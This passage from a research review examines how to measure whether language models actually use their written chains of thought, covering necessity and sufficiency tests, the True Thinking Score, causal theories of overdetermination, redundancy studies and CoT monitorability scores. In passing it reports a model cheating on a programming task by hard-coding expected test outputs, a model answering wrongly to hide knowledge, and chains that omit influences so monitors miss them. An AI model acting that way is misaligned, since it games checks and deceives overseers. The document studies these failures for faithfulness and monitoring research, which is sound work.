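An experiment with artificial tasks gives better evidence that necessity can measure something real, because it compares a model with itself. Deleting a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3 per cent of the time when a review had one clear cue, and 35 per cent of the time when it had conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. The figure rose from 8 to 28 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18 to 30 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. The paper says conflicting cues consistently produced the highest necessity in these three models, but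 GPT-OSS-120B's necessity was higher, at 43 per cent, on a sequence of sums. Asking a model to justify each step made almost no difference. DeepSeek-V3.2's necessity on ordinary reviews was 15.4 per cent with that instruction and 14.1 per cent without it.

### The True Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues cut the chain off after the step under test and make the model answer immediately. In their True Thinking Score, sufficiency counts in a step's favor. They introduce the score with a geometry problem in which the model must find the distance between the centres of the inscribed and circumscribed circles of a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15.

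Suppose one step in a chain finds the two radii, r = 4 and R = 65/8, and the next puts them into Euler's formula, which gives the squared distance as R(R − 2r). The chain needs both steps, so spoiling either one would prevent it from reaching the answer. In another chain, one step gets the answer from Euler's formula and a later step checks it with coordinates. Either step is enough on its own, as in the double computation, so a test of necessity would mark the check as useless even if the model actually carried it out.

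The remedy is to test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them corrupted. Let y* be the model's answer after its full chain, whether or not it is correct. Let s be the step being tested, C the steps before it, and s′ and C′ their corrupted versions. Every test includes the question.

necessity effect = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)

sufficiency effect = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)

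The True Thinking Score averages the absolute values of the two effects, so it runs from 0 to 1. A step that moves the model away from its eventual answer counts as much as one that moves it towards that answer, because the score is meant to measure whether the model uses the step at all.

Zhao and colleagues alter a step by shifting its numbers by up to 3 in either direction, leaving the wording unchanged. If a step has no numbers, they delete it. For commonsense questions, they have GPT-5 write a subtly wrong version of the step, for instance by changing "bookstores" to "train stations" in a sentence about where magazines are sold.

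Suppose that altering the coordinate check lowers the probability of y* from 0.95 to 0.93 when Euler's formula is intact, and from 0.80 to 0.10 when the formula is spoiled. The two effects, 0.02 and 0.70, average to 0.36, which is the check's score. Zhao and colleagues point out that the method of Yu and colleagues would measure only the 0.02 effect, since it never alters the earlier steps.

#### How to read the scores

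The scores were very low. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the average step on AIME problems scored about 0.03. Only 6.4 per cent of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3 per cent above 0.7. The researchers conclude that the model uses only a small part of what it writes.

The figure of 2.3 per cent overstates the case, because a step can be indispensable and still score no more than 0.5. For example, when the radii are right, altering the step that puts them into Euler's formula might lower the probability of y* from 0.95 to 0.05. When the radii are wrong, the model misses y* whatever this step contains, so the sufficiency effect is near zero and the score is 0.45. A step that is sufficient but not necessary also scores at most 0.5. To score higher, a step has to matter in both contexts, and the most obvious candidate is a line that states the answer.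 If the model copies its reply from that line, altering the line changes the reply regardless of the earlier steps.

A step's score also depends on its position. The model has to answer straight after the step, so an early step can affect the score only if the model can already do the rest without writing. On a hard problem, the probability of y* may be close to zero after the first few steps, with or without an alteration, so those steps will score close to zero even if everything later depends on them. Later steps did score higher on average. Zhao and colleagues also found that steps on AIME scored about as low as those on easier problems, and take this as evidence against the idea that harder problems make written reasoning more faithful. But harder problems usually need longer chains, in which more of the steps come before the model can finish without writing, so scores would tend to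 be low even if the reasoning were faithful.

The results on self-checking depend less on position, since a check normally comes after the model has an answer. About 12 per cent of Qwen-2.5's self-verification steps scored below 0.005, as did 21 per cent of those of Nemotron-1.5B, another small reasoning model. In one example, the model has found that the side of an octagon is about 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", computes 10√2 − 10 to more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. These passages often contained enough to recover the right answer, but when the researchers corrupted the steps before them, the model failed to use the checks and always gave a wrong answer. The score can still overlook a step that duplicates what the model can get directly from the question, because the question remains in both contexts.

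#### Steering as a test of the score

There is no direct way to check whether a model really used a step, so Zhao and colleagues looked for indirect confirmation in the model's hidden states. They averaged the hidden states over steps with scores of at least 0.9, did the same for steps with a score of zero, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the model's internal space. If the score identifies steps that the model uses, adding this direction to a step's hidden states should make the model give that step more weight, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

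The first experiment used cases in which the model ignored an altered step and still answered correctly. On problems from AMC, an easier contest than AIME, adding the direction at the most effective layer made Qwen-2.5 give a wrong answer in 55.0 per cent of cases. A random direction did so in 4.0 per cent, and a direction derived from a test that leaves the step out did so in 1.5 per cent. The second experiment used cases in which an altered step had led the model to a wrong answer. Subtracting the direction restored the right answer in 55.7 per cent of these, compared with 26.9 and 28.6 per cent for the other two directions. The advantage was smaller for Llama-3.1, where scaling up the model's attention to the step worked better in the first experiment.

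They also tried selecting steps by the necessity effect alone. On the MATH problem set, the resulting direction changed fewer answers, 10.0 instead of 38.0 per cent in one test and 41.6 instead of 62.5 per cent in the other. This is the most direct evidence for giving sufficiency a plus sign in the score. But requiring both effects probably selects more lines that state the answer, which could also explain the difference. The direction may then encode something like "copy the result from here". Such a direction would also make a model follow an altered step, but this would not show that the model had reasoned through the high-scoring steps.

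The direction that Zhao and colleagues derived from AMC problems with the full score also changed Qwen-2.5's answers on other problem sets. On MATH, it changed the answer in 49.8 per cent of cases in the first test and 69.2 per cent in the second, compared with 2.0 and 30.2 per cent for a random direction. On AIME, the figures were 55.5 and 53.6 per cent, compared with 1.5 and 21.4 per cent for a random direction.

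### For or against

Of the two scores that use single-step sufficiency, one can be high when the other is low. Suppose a model's answer is lost whenever any step is altered or deleted, and each step can also produce the answer alone. Each step's True Thinking Score is then close to 1, its maximum, but the chain's score in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* is zero. If every step is needed but none is enough alone, the chain gets that paper's maximum score of 1, but each step's True Thinking Score is only about 0.5.

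Part of the conflict comes from using one word for two measurements. The sufficiency test in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* does not subtract how often the model would give the same answer from the question alone. A model that recalls 9901 and ignores its chain therefore recovers its answer from any sentence, and each sentence looks sufficient. Zhao and colleagues compare the step with an altered version of itself, which cancels out anything the model gets from the question, so the same sentences score zero. Both methods rightly give the recall case a low result. The minus sign roughly detects when the model answers directly from the question, but asking the question without any steps and subtracting that rate would be cleaner.

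Disagreement remains over how to treat steps that state the answer. When the chain ends with "so the answer is 9901" and the model copies the number, the line strongly influences the model's answer, and the True Thinking Score correctly reflects this. But calling the line "true thinking" is misleading, because it contains no reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) measures whether sets of steps are sufficient. It removes as a "shortcut" any step that contains the formatted final answer or passes the sufficiency threshold alone, because one such step would make every set that includes it look sufficient.

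The discarding rule goes too far for an independent check. Suppose someone works out 9901 by squaring and then adds the line 99 × 100 + 1 = 9901, which is sufficient by itself. If the model relies on this line when the squaring is spoiled, the line has a real role, and it seems wrong to delete it or count it against the chain. Giving sufficiency a plus sign suits this case better, but it suits the copied answer equally well. So sufficiency doesn't distinguish a derivation from a statement of its result, whichever sign it gets.

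Reporting the necessity and sufficiency effects separately would be more informative, because a True Thinking Score of 0.45 may belong to either a step the model needed or a redundant one. A low score on the other scale may mean either that no step was needed or that each was sufficient on its own. The table lists the choices that make the three methods hard to compare.

| Method | Unit tested | Baseline | Target answer | Sign given to sufficiency |
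|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | One step and everything that follows from it | A new continuation that avoids the step's content | The correct answer | Positive, but required only of the whole chain |
| *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* | One sentence, with the rest of the chain left in place | Deletion for necessity; none for sufficiency | The model's original answer | Negative |
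| Zhao and colleagues | One sentence, with everything after it removed | The same sentence with its numbers changed, or deletion if it has none | The model's answer after the full chain | Positive |

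## Redundant and overdetermined answers

If deleting a step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored that step, or something else may have taken its place. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about causes with backups, and their definitions also apply to chains of thought.

### Causes with a backup

On the simplest view, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on this idea in 1973 and later revised it heavily because of doubts about how it handled backup causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

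Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the breakage depends on neither throw. This is overdetermination. In pre-emption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there. Her throw is plainly the cause, but the breakage still doesn't depend on it, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

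In the 1960s J. L. Mackie looked instead at sets of conditions. A short circuit can't burn down a house by itself, but it can if there is flammable material nearby. Lightning or arson could also have started the fire. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In 1985 Richard Wright, drawing on Mackie and on the legal writers Hart and Honoré, proposed the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recommends this test to the Scottish courts. Suppose two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. Each fire forms a sufficient set with the dry timber, and the timber alone is not sufficient, so each fire is a cause.

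Pre-emption is harder, because Billy's throw also seems to belong to a sufficient set until we add that the bottle had gone by the time his rock got there. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definitions of actual causation, which concern the causes of one particular event, take such intermediate facts into account. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, sets out Halpern's more recent version. A set of factors caused an outcome if:

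1. the outcome occurred;
2. it would not have occurred if the factors had been different and certain other facts, possibly none, had stayed as they actually were;
3. no smaller part of the set meets these conditions.

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's rock never touches the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was the cause. If both rocks hit at once, the bottle survives only if we remove both throws. The cause is then the pair of throws, and each throw is part of it.

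*A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) reports that Halpern called the two halves of the central condition in an earlier version of the Halpern-Pearl definition the necessity condition and the sufficiency condition. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) drops the sufficiency condition, which holds automatically when the other facts keep their actual values.

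Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, treat causation as a matter of degree. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so its responsibility is 1. In an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given vote became decisive, so each vote's responsibility is 1/6.

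Under Halpern's newer definition, whether one action counts as a cause can depend on the alternatives to another. In one of Dyrkolbotn's cases, Julie gives Bob a lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half a lethal dose. If Julie could have given him nothing, Jane isn't a cause, because changing Julie's action alone would have saved Bob. If Julie's only alternative was half a lethal dose, Jane becomes part of the cause, although her own action is the same. Dyrkolbotn considers this a defect. Similarly, whether one step in a chain of thought counts as a cause can depend on the baseline the tester chooses for another step.

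### Redundancy in a chain

Suppose a model running at temperature zero works out 99² + 99 + 1 in writing and answers 9901. It may take the answer from its chain even though it could have recalled it. If the tester removes the chain, the model recalls the answer instead, and its output stays the same. PN is 0 and PS is undefined, as in the recall case. This is pre-emption, with recall as the backup cause, like Billy.

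In the double computation, removing one derivation gives a PN of 0 and an undefined PS, while removing both gives a PN and PS of 1. The text shows that two sufficient derivations were available, but not whether the model used both, which would be overdetermination, or only the one it wrote last.

A restated step resembles a second derivation, since deleting either copy leaves the result in the text. But the later copy came from the earlier one, so a mistake in the first would probably appear in both. A restatement therefore offers almost no protection against mistakes, unlike a second derivation, which offers some.

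If the tester deletes a step and lets the model continue writing, the model may write the step again. Its ability to redo the work is then a backup that wasn't needed while the step was there.

| Case | What the tester removes | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used chain beside a working direct route | The whole chain | 0 | Undefined |
| Two derivations | One derivation | 0 | Undefined |
| Two derivations | Both derivations | 1 | 1 |
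| Restated step | One copy | 0 | Undefined |
| Restated step | Both copies and every later line that reveals the result | 1 | 1 |
| Step the model can write again | The step and the text after it, with rewriting allowed | 0 | Undefined |
| Step the model can write again | The step and the text after it, with an immediate answer | 1 | 1 |

The last row assumes that the model can't finish the sum without writing. Real backups occasionally fail, so PS is defined, but it describes only the few runs in which they do.

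Mueller writes about the components inside a neural network, where researchers have already found pre-emption. Some components take over when a tester disables others. Mueller writes that disabling components one at a time would find the original cause but miss the backup. That is true only if the backup is weaker than the original, since the test would miss both if the backup were perfect. As of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller suggests that the contributions of several components usually add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect.

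When a model has written two derivations of the same answer, deleting one may make the answer less probable without changing it. For example, the probability of 9901 might fall from 0.99 to 0.95. This is a reason to measure the probability of the model's answer as well as the answer itself. But if the remaining derivation already makes the model almost certain, the probability will fall little or not at all.

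Mueller also warns against treating dependence as transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Written reasoning can have the same structure. Suppose a model writes 99² = 9701, notices the slip, corrects it to 9801 and reaches the right answer. The answer depends on the correction, and the correction on the slip, but the model didn't need the slip to get the answer right. A tester therefore can't show that an early step mattered to the answer by showing that each step mattered to the next.

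### Why two outcomes are not enough

Two models that can both recall the answer 9901 might write the same squaring method before giving it. If one takes its answer from the written steps and recalls it only when they are missing, the text is faithful. If the other always recalls the answer and ignores the steps, the same text is unfaithful.

Let A(c) be a model's answer with its chain c, and A(b) its answer under a baseline b, here an empty chain. Any score based on these two outcomes is a function f(A(c), A(b)). The pair is (9901, 9901) both for the model that uses its chain and for the model that ignores it, so no such score can separate them. In particular, PN is 0 and PS is undefined for both.

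Random sampling doesn't avoid the problem. The score then depends only on the joint distribution of A(c) and A(b), and two such models can share that distribution. More runs only improve the estimate of it. A tester who started out 70 per cent confident that the model had used its chain has no reason to change that figure, because these outcomes are equally likely whether or not it did.

Any threshold on such a score will therefore pass both chains or fail both, giving the wrong result for one of them. Adding more baselines doesn't help if the model can recall the answer under all of them. The model would still answer 9901 if given a row of dots, a truncated chain or an empty chain.

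Under Halpern's definition, we would show that the chain caused the answer by holding the direct route at its actual contribution, which was nothing, and then removing the chain. A tester who can only edit the text cannot do this, because removing the chain makes the model use the direct route. Blocking the direct route, for example by masking the question, requires access to the model's internals. This would distinguish these two models if the one that normally ignores its chain continued to ignore it, but that model might start using its chain once the question was masked.

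### Substituting a chain that leads elsewhere

For neural network components, Mueller recommends adding causes as well as removing them, by activating a normally inactive component and checking whether the effect appears. The equivalent for written reasoning is to substitute a chain that leads to a different answer, such as one that squares 99 incorrectly and ends at 9811. The chain and the direct route then lead to different answers, so the model's answer can show which of them it follows.

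The table adds two further models to the two above.

| How the model answers | Original chain | No chain | Chain ending at 9801 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the chain and recalls only if it is missing | 9901 | 9901 | 9801 |
| Always recalls | 9901 | 9901 | 9901 |
| Uses the chain unless it conflicts with what the model recalls | 9901 | 9901 | 9901 |
| Recalls unless the chain contradicts it, then gives way to the chain | 9901 | 9901 | 9801 |

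The substitution distinguishes a model that uses its chain from one that always recalls the answer. But a model that used the original chain may detect the conflict and reject the altered chain, and one that recalled its original answer may change it to match the altered text. The previous proof applies again, because models that agree on all three outcomes can still have reached the original answer in different ways.

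The substitution measures the effect of a different chain on a different answer. If the model switches to 9801 when it would otherwise have answered 9901, the altered chain was both necessary and sufficient for 9801. The switch shows that the model is disposed to follow text of this kind, which makes it more plausible that the model followed its original chain. How much more plausible depends on how often models follow text they would not otherwise have used.

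The edits by Somov and colleagues come close to this test. When the verdict matched the model's original list of yes-or-no answers but not the edited list, some models may have ignored the list from the start, while others may have used it until an edit made it look wrong. Subtle edits should make the second explanation less likely, because a model that checks its chain is more likely to notice an absurd number than a slightly wrong one.

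### An example with three steps

Suppose a student may take a course if she is enrolled and has passed either algebra or statistics. A model has to establish these facts from a long record, and can do so only by writing them out. Its chain has three steps, in this order: she is enrolled (a), she has passed algebra (b1), and she has passed statistics (b2). The correct answer is "yes", and the model gives it only when the text contains a and at least one of b1 and b2.

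If the tester deletes steps one at a time, only deleting step a changes the answer. If the tester deletes one of the exam results, b1 or b2, the model still has the other. Single deletions would therefore make both exam results look irrelevant to the decision, although the model needs at least one of them to answer "yes".

Wright's test counts all three steps as causes. Step b1 is a necessary element of the sufficient set {a, b1}, b2 is a necessary element of {a, b2}, and a is necessary to both. Responsibility also shows how much backup each step has. Step a is decisive without any other change, so its responsibility is 1. Steps b1 and b2 each become decisive after one other change, the deletion of the other step in the pair, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

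The True Thinking Score was meant to detect redundant steps, but it misses b2. When a and b1 are intact, corrupting b2 doesn't change the answer. The score's second test corrupts a and b1 together, so the model can't answer "yes" whatever b2 contains. Because corrupting b2 has no effect in either test, its score is zero. If the tester corrupted b1 but not a, b2 would decide the answer.

Even step a scores zero, because the test makes the model answer immediately after it. At that point neither exam result is in the text, so the answer is "no" whether or not a is intact. Step b1 scores 0.5, because it determines the answer when a is intact and has no effect when a is corrupted.

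| Step | PN when deleted alone | True Thinking Score | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: enrolled | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b1: passed algebra | 0 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| b2: passed statistics | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

If the model had written b2 before b1, their True Thinking Scores would be the other way round. Their responsibilities would not change.

### Sufficient sets and breaking sets

Testing sets of steps reveals more than testing steps one at a time. A minimal sufficient set produces the answer when all other steps are deleted, but not if any of its own steps is also deleted. In this example, the minimal sufficient sets are {a, b1} and {a, b2}. Deleting a minimal breaking set changes the answer, but deleting only part of it does not. The minimal breaking sets here are {a} and {b1, b2}.

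Either family of sets can be calculated from the other by finding its minimal hitting sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a family. To hit both {a} and {b1, b2}, a set needs a and one of the exam results, so the minimal hitting sets are {a, b1} and {a, b2}. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit both {a, b1} and {a, b2} are {a} and {b1, b2}.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves this duality for classifiers. An answer to "why?" is a minimal set of input features that guarantees the prediction. An answer to "why not?" is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values are free to vary. As *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) states the duality, each explanation of one kind is a minimal hitting set of all explanations of the other kind.

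If adding steps to a chain never destroys an answer, a set of steps is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one step from every breaking set. If a set S contains no step from some breaking set B, then all of S remains after B is deleted. The remaining steps don't produce the answer, so S can't produce it either. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, deleting every step outside S removes the answer, so those deleted steps form a breaking set that shares no step with S.

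Deleting steps one at a time finds only the steps that belong to every minimal sufficient set, so it misses any step that has a substitute.

The proviso matters because adding a step to a chain can change the answer. Suppose a chain contains a correct derivation d, a line w with a false claim that d contains a slip, and a line c that withdraws the claim. The derivation alone is sufficient. Removing c leaves d and w, and the model then gives a wrong answer, so {c} is a breaking set. But {c} shares no step with the sufficient set {d}, so the duality fails. Classifier explanations avoid this problem by requiring a sufficient set to guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Similarly, we can call a set of steps sufficient only if the model still gives the same answer whichever of the other steps the tester puts back. The set {d, c} passes this test, but {d} fails because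 putting back w alone produces the wrong answer.

Finding all these sets takes a lot of computation because a chain of T steps has 2^T subsets, which is 1,024 for ten steps and more than a billion for thirty. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (Chowdhury and Manocha, 2026) therefore uses a greedy search. The search repeatedly deletes the step whose removal seems least harmful, provided the answer stays the same, and stops when deleting any remaining step would change the answer. For thirty steps this takes at most 465 checks.

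The result is one sufficient set from which no single step can be removed, though a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the chain. Suppose one line states the answer and two earlier lines together imply it. If the search deletes the statement first, it ends with two steps when one would have been enough. In the course example, it would return either {a, b1} or {a, b2} without revealing the other. Deleting each pair of steps in turn would expose {b1, b2}, and a thirty-step chain has only 435 pairs. But if the model writes the same result four times, a tester may have to delete all four copies together.

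### Would low necessity require a thousand routes?

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* considers whether redundancy could account for its very low necessity scores and concludes that it can't. Suppose a model has k independent routes to an answer, each sufficient by itself. Deleting one step disrupts at most one route, or a share 1/k of the total. From this the paper derives

necessity ≤ 1/k, and therefore k ≤ 1/necessity

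Deleting a step of the written reasoning changed GPT-5.4's verdict on film reviews only 0.1 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that explaining this by redundancy would require at least 1,000 independent routes to a verdict of "positive" or "negative", which they consider absurd.

But the inequality sets only a maximum on k, the number of routes. If necessity is 0.001, k is at most 1,000, so there could be just two routes. Two fully sufficient routes with no step in common reduce necessity to 0, because deleting any single step disrupts at most one route and the other still produces the answer.

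The paper makes the same mistake at the other end of the scale, where it infers from MiniMax-M2.5's necessity of 37 per cent on reviews that the model has about three routes. Three independent routes, each sufficient, would again give a necessity of 0. The 37 per cent could arise if every step was needed on 37 per cent of the reviews and the model had two complete routes on the rest.

None of this shows that GPT-5.4 used its reasoning. The model could see the review during every test and could probably judge most reviews directly. Necessity would be close to zero whether it did so and ignored its chain, or relied on the chain but could have fallen back on the review. We can't tell from the scores which happened, and the argument about a thousand routes doesn't rule out either explanation.

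### How common redundancy is

Chowdhury and Manocha looked for the smallest set of steps that preserves a model's answer, which they call a minimal core. They applied a greedy search to reasoning chains from GPT-5 and three open models on six sets of problems, including mathematics, science and commonsense questions. On average, the search removed 46 per cent of the steps, cutting chains from 9.9 steps to 5.3. GPT-5's chains shrank from 9.8 steps to 3.8 on grade-school word problems, but only from 11.4 to 6.0 on the much harder AIME problems.

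The shortened chains gave the original answer in 86 per cent of cases. If the checks were repeatable, the figure should be 100 per cent, because the search is supposed to accept a deletion only if the answer stays the same, and the researchers prove that the final set is sufficient. Random variation between runs might explain the difference, in which case some of the removed steps were not safe to remove.

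The measured redundancy also depends on the method. When the researchers required the probabilities of the possible answers to stay close to their original values, the removable share fell to 39 or 34 per cent, depending on the tolerance. The share was 51 per cent when they split chains into sentences and 33 per cent when they split them into paragraphs. The choice of steps to delete also mattered. With 40 per cent of the steps gone, greedy deletion preserved 84 per cent of answers and random deletion only 57 per cent.

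Chowdhury and Manocha also measured how much removing each step on its own reduced support for the answer. On average, three steps accounted for 65 per cent of the total. They point out that duplicate steps may each score low even if together they support the answer. When a few steps account for most of the total, the others may therefore have been useless, or other steps may have been able to replace them.

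Another way to look for redundancy is to find when the model first reaches its answer. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) asked five reasoning models for a trial answer after each step of their reasoning on mathematics and science problems. Between 41 and 52 per cent of the reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one.

That is an upper estimate of how much the models wrote after settling on an answer, since a model can reach its eventual answer, abandon it and return to it later. On a multiple-choice question, the first match may also be a lucky guess. Bürger and colleagues used a stricter criterion, counting from the point after which the most probable answer no longer changed. An answer that stays the same for a few steps can still change later. When Min and colleagues looked for the first run of three identical trial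 answers, the answer was wrong 64 per cent of the time on average, and the model later corrected it in more than half of those cases.

The paper's early-stopping method gives a more cautious estimate. It waits until the reasoning becomes repetitive, then checks that the trial answer is stable and that the model's confidence in it is high. This reduced token use by 26.2 per cent on average, counting the tokens used for trial answers, without reducing accuracy. At least a quarter of the tokens were therefore unnecessary for maintaining accuracy on these problems, and some of the remaining text may also be redundant.

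Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. They took 1,880 correct chains from four reasoning models, cut each chain after every step, and made the model answer at each cut. Depending on the model and the problem set, 61 to 93 per cent of the steps came after the model could first give the correct answer. In six of the eight combinations, the median chain needed only its first step.

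The shortest chain Zhai and colleagues tested had one step, so they did not test whether the model could have answered with none. If a model can solve a problem directly, their measure credits the first step, even if that step only restates the question. On MATH-500, the redundancy of Qwen3-30B-Thinking's chains was 90.9 per cent when Qwen3 itself answered from the shortened text, but 31.0 per cent when GPT-4o mini did. They suggest that Qwen3 has an affinity for its own style of reasoning. The gap may also exist because Qwen3 was better at solving the problems from the question alone.

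A third possibility is that Qwen3 continued to reason after the cut. In experiments by Min and colleagues, the same model scored 91.8 per cent on MATH-500 when told to skip its reasoning and 94.4 per cent normally. But it wrote about half as many tokens as usual, far more than a bare answer needs. If something similar happened in the truncation tests, the opening step was not sufficient by itself, because the model supplied the missing steps in its reply.

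Zhai and colleagues attribute the excess to training that rewards correct answers regardless of length. They prove that under such a reward, no finite expected amount of reasoning is optimal. The proof requires that more reasoning can always raise the chance of success, since otherwise the model could stop at its best point and lose nothing. Min and colleagues observe that models sometimes drift from a correct answer to a wrong one, so the theorem is better read as an idealisation. It is still plausible that training does little to remove extra text that occasionally helps and is never penalised. The length penalty that Zhai and colleagues propose could eliminate restatements and repeated checks, but the model might still be able to reach the answer without the chain, so PN for the whole chain could still be zero.

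## Reasoning that was needed but leaves out an influence

If a model can't reach an answer without writing, its chain didn't begin as a justification of that answer, but it may still omit something that affected the answer. For example, a model might need several paragraphs to diagnose a patient and favor one diagnosis partly because the patient is male, yet never write that the patient's sex made a difference. Bürger and colleagues found such omissions in chains that had passed their forced-answer test.

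### What the model needs the chain for

Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of necessity, based on what the model needs the chain for. In their diagnosis example, a reader wants to know about the influence of the patient's age.

| Level | What the model needs the chain for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model can diagnose the patient at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must convert laboratory values in writing, but can allow for age in a single pass |
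| 2 | Processing the factor | Age subtly biases the written calculation, and the model can't apply its influence separately |
| 3 | Many consecutive passes devoted mainly to the factor | The model has to work at length on what the patient's age implies |

Each level also includes the requirements of the lower ones. Bürger and colleagues apply the scale to a model that cheats on a programming task. The model may have to reason at length to understand the task and realise it can't solve it honestly. But the cheat may be as simple as hard-coding the expected test outputs, and the model could decide to do that in a single pass. In that case, the model needed the reasoning but didn't have to write down its decision to cheat.

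Bürger and colleagues say that the experiments in which Emmons and colleagues found that models struggled to evade monitors were very likely at Level 3. They expect chains of thought to reveal a factor once the model has to devote enough consecutive passes to it, but they didn't test this. They also note that a model could in principle reason about one thing while writing about another.

### Estimating how often a factor mattered

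To estimate a factor's influence, the researchers sample chains with and without the sentence that states it, and compare how often the model answers correctly. They calculate the excess fraction as before, except that the cause is now a factor in the question instead of the chain. Suppose the model's rate of correct diagnoses is 0.50 when the prompt includes the patient's sex and 0.38 when it doesn't. The excess fraction is (0.50 − 0.38)/0.50, or 0.24, so at least 24 per cent of the correct answers depended on including the patient's sex.

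If chains disclose what influenced the answer, they should state this factor's influence at least that often. The score compares the two rates:

score = share of correct responses whose chain states the influence / excess fraction

The score can't exceed 1. If 6 per cent of the correct responses state that the patient's sex mattered, the score is 0.06/0.24, or 0.25.

This score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues on whether a monitor can detect specified properties of a model's behavior. They call the excess fraction the "minimum attributable-to-intervention fraction" and illustrate it with a hint on a four-option question. Without the hint, the model guesses and picks the hinted option 25 per cent of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks that option 85 per cent of the time.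 The excess fraction is (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or 0.71, although the model followed the hint in 0.80/0.85, or 94 per cent, of the cases where it picked the hinted option.

The difference comes from answers that the model took from the hint but would have guessed anyway. This is pre-emption again, with the lucky guess as the backup cause. The score doesn't penalize chains for omitting the hint in those cases, so it is lenient towards the model.

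The OpenAI score is so lenient that a high score proves little. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how often a monitor detects the influence, counting only answers that would not have occurred without the factor. They proved that the OpenAI score is the upper bound on this rate and that the lower bound is (s + e − 1)/e, or zero if that is negative, where s is the share of responses in which the monitor detects the influence and e is the excess fraction.

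In the example with an excess fraction of 0.24, chains that state the influence in 24 per cent of correct responses get a perfect score on the upper bound. But the lower bound is zero, because the factor may have made no difference in any of those responses. Even if 90 per cent of the chains state the influence, the lower bound is only 0.58. An upper bound near zero is much more informative, because it means the chains rarely disclosed the influence however we match statements to answers. The choice of bound can also reverse a conclusion. When Fu, Li and colleagues trained a small model to disclose such influences, a measure based on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points on one set of tasks, while the lower-bound version fell by 6.22.

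A model could also get a perfect score by calling every factor influential. Guan and colleagues guard against this by combining the score with the rate at which the monitor correctly flags nothing. Bürger and colleagues use the score alone because their experiments can't identify responses that a factor did not influence. This weakness matters less for their main results, which are models' failures to disclose an influence.

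### Patients and athletes

The three difficult tasks give the model many facts, and the researchers can delete any of them. The thyroid records have 22 attributes, including age, sex, medication and laboratory values. The second medical task uses synthetic patients, described by age, sex and their answers to interview questions. In the Olympic task, the model has to name an athlete's sport from eight attributes, such as height, weight and the host city.

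Bürger and colleagues applied the two thresholds from the forced-answer test to each record. With the factor in the prompt, the forced-answer rate had to be below 0.01, and the factor had to raise the rate with a chain by more than 0.08. They reported a result for an attribute only if more than five records of the same class met both thresholds.

For each condition, they sampled two independent batches of 1,000 chains, one to decide whether the factor's effect was large enough and the other to calculate the score. With a single batch, a factor whose true effect was near the threshold would tend to qualify only when chance had exaggerated its effect. This would make the excess fraction too large and the score too low, so the chains would look less open than they were. A factor with no effect has at most about a 0.02 per cent chance of passing the threshold with 1,000 chains per condition,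 compared with up to 14 per cent with 100.

OpenAI had run into a similar problem. In one of its tests, a model had an incentive to hide its knowledge by answering wrongly, and the monitor seemed to get worse at catching this late in the model's training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the decline to noise. By then the incentive had almost no effect on the answers, and many of the questions that still qualified did so by chance. They too now use separate samples for selection and scoring, drawing 30 per condition and then splitting them.

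Full sampling of 500 thyroid records would take 23 million chains, because the researchers would have to test each record with all 22 attributes and again with each one removed. They therefore began with only 200 chains for each deletion, and dropped an attribute from further testing if its apparent effect was below 0.03.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the chains and labelled each attribute as absent, merely mentioned or influential. Only "influential" counted as disclosure, because models often restate the patient's details before they start to reason. The labels matched the researchers' own in 93 to 95 per cent of cases. For every failure they found, the researchers read ten chains that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had marked as not using the attribute, and agreed with the label each time.

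#### What the chains left out

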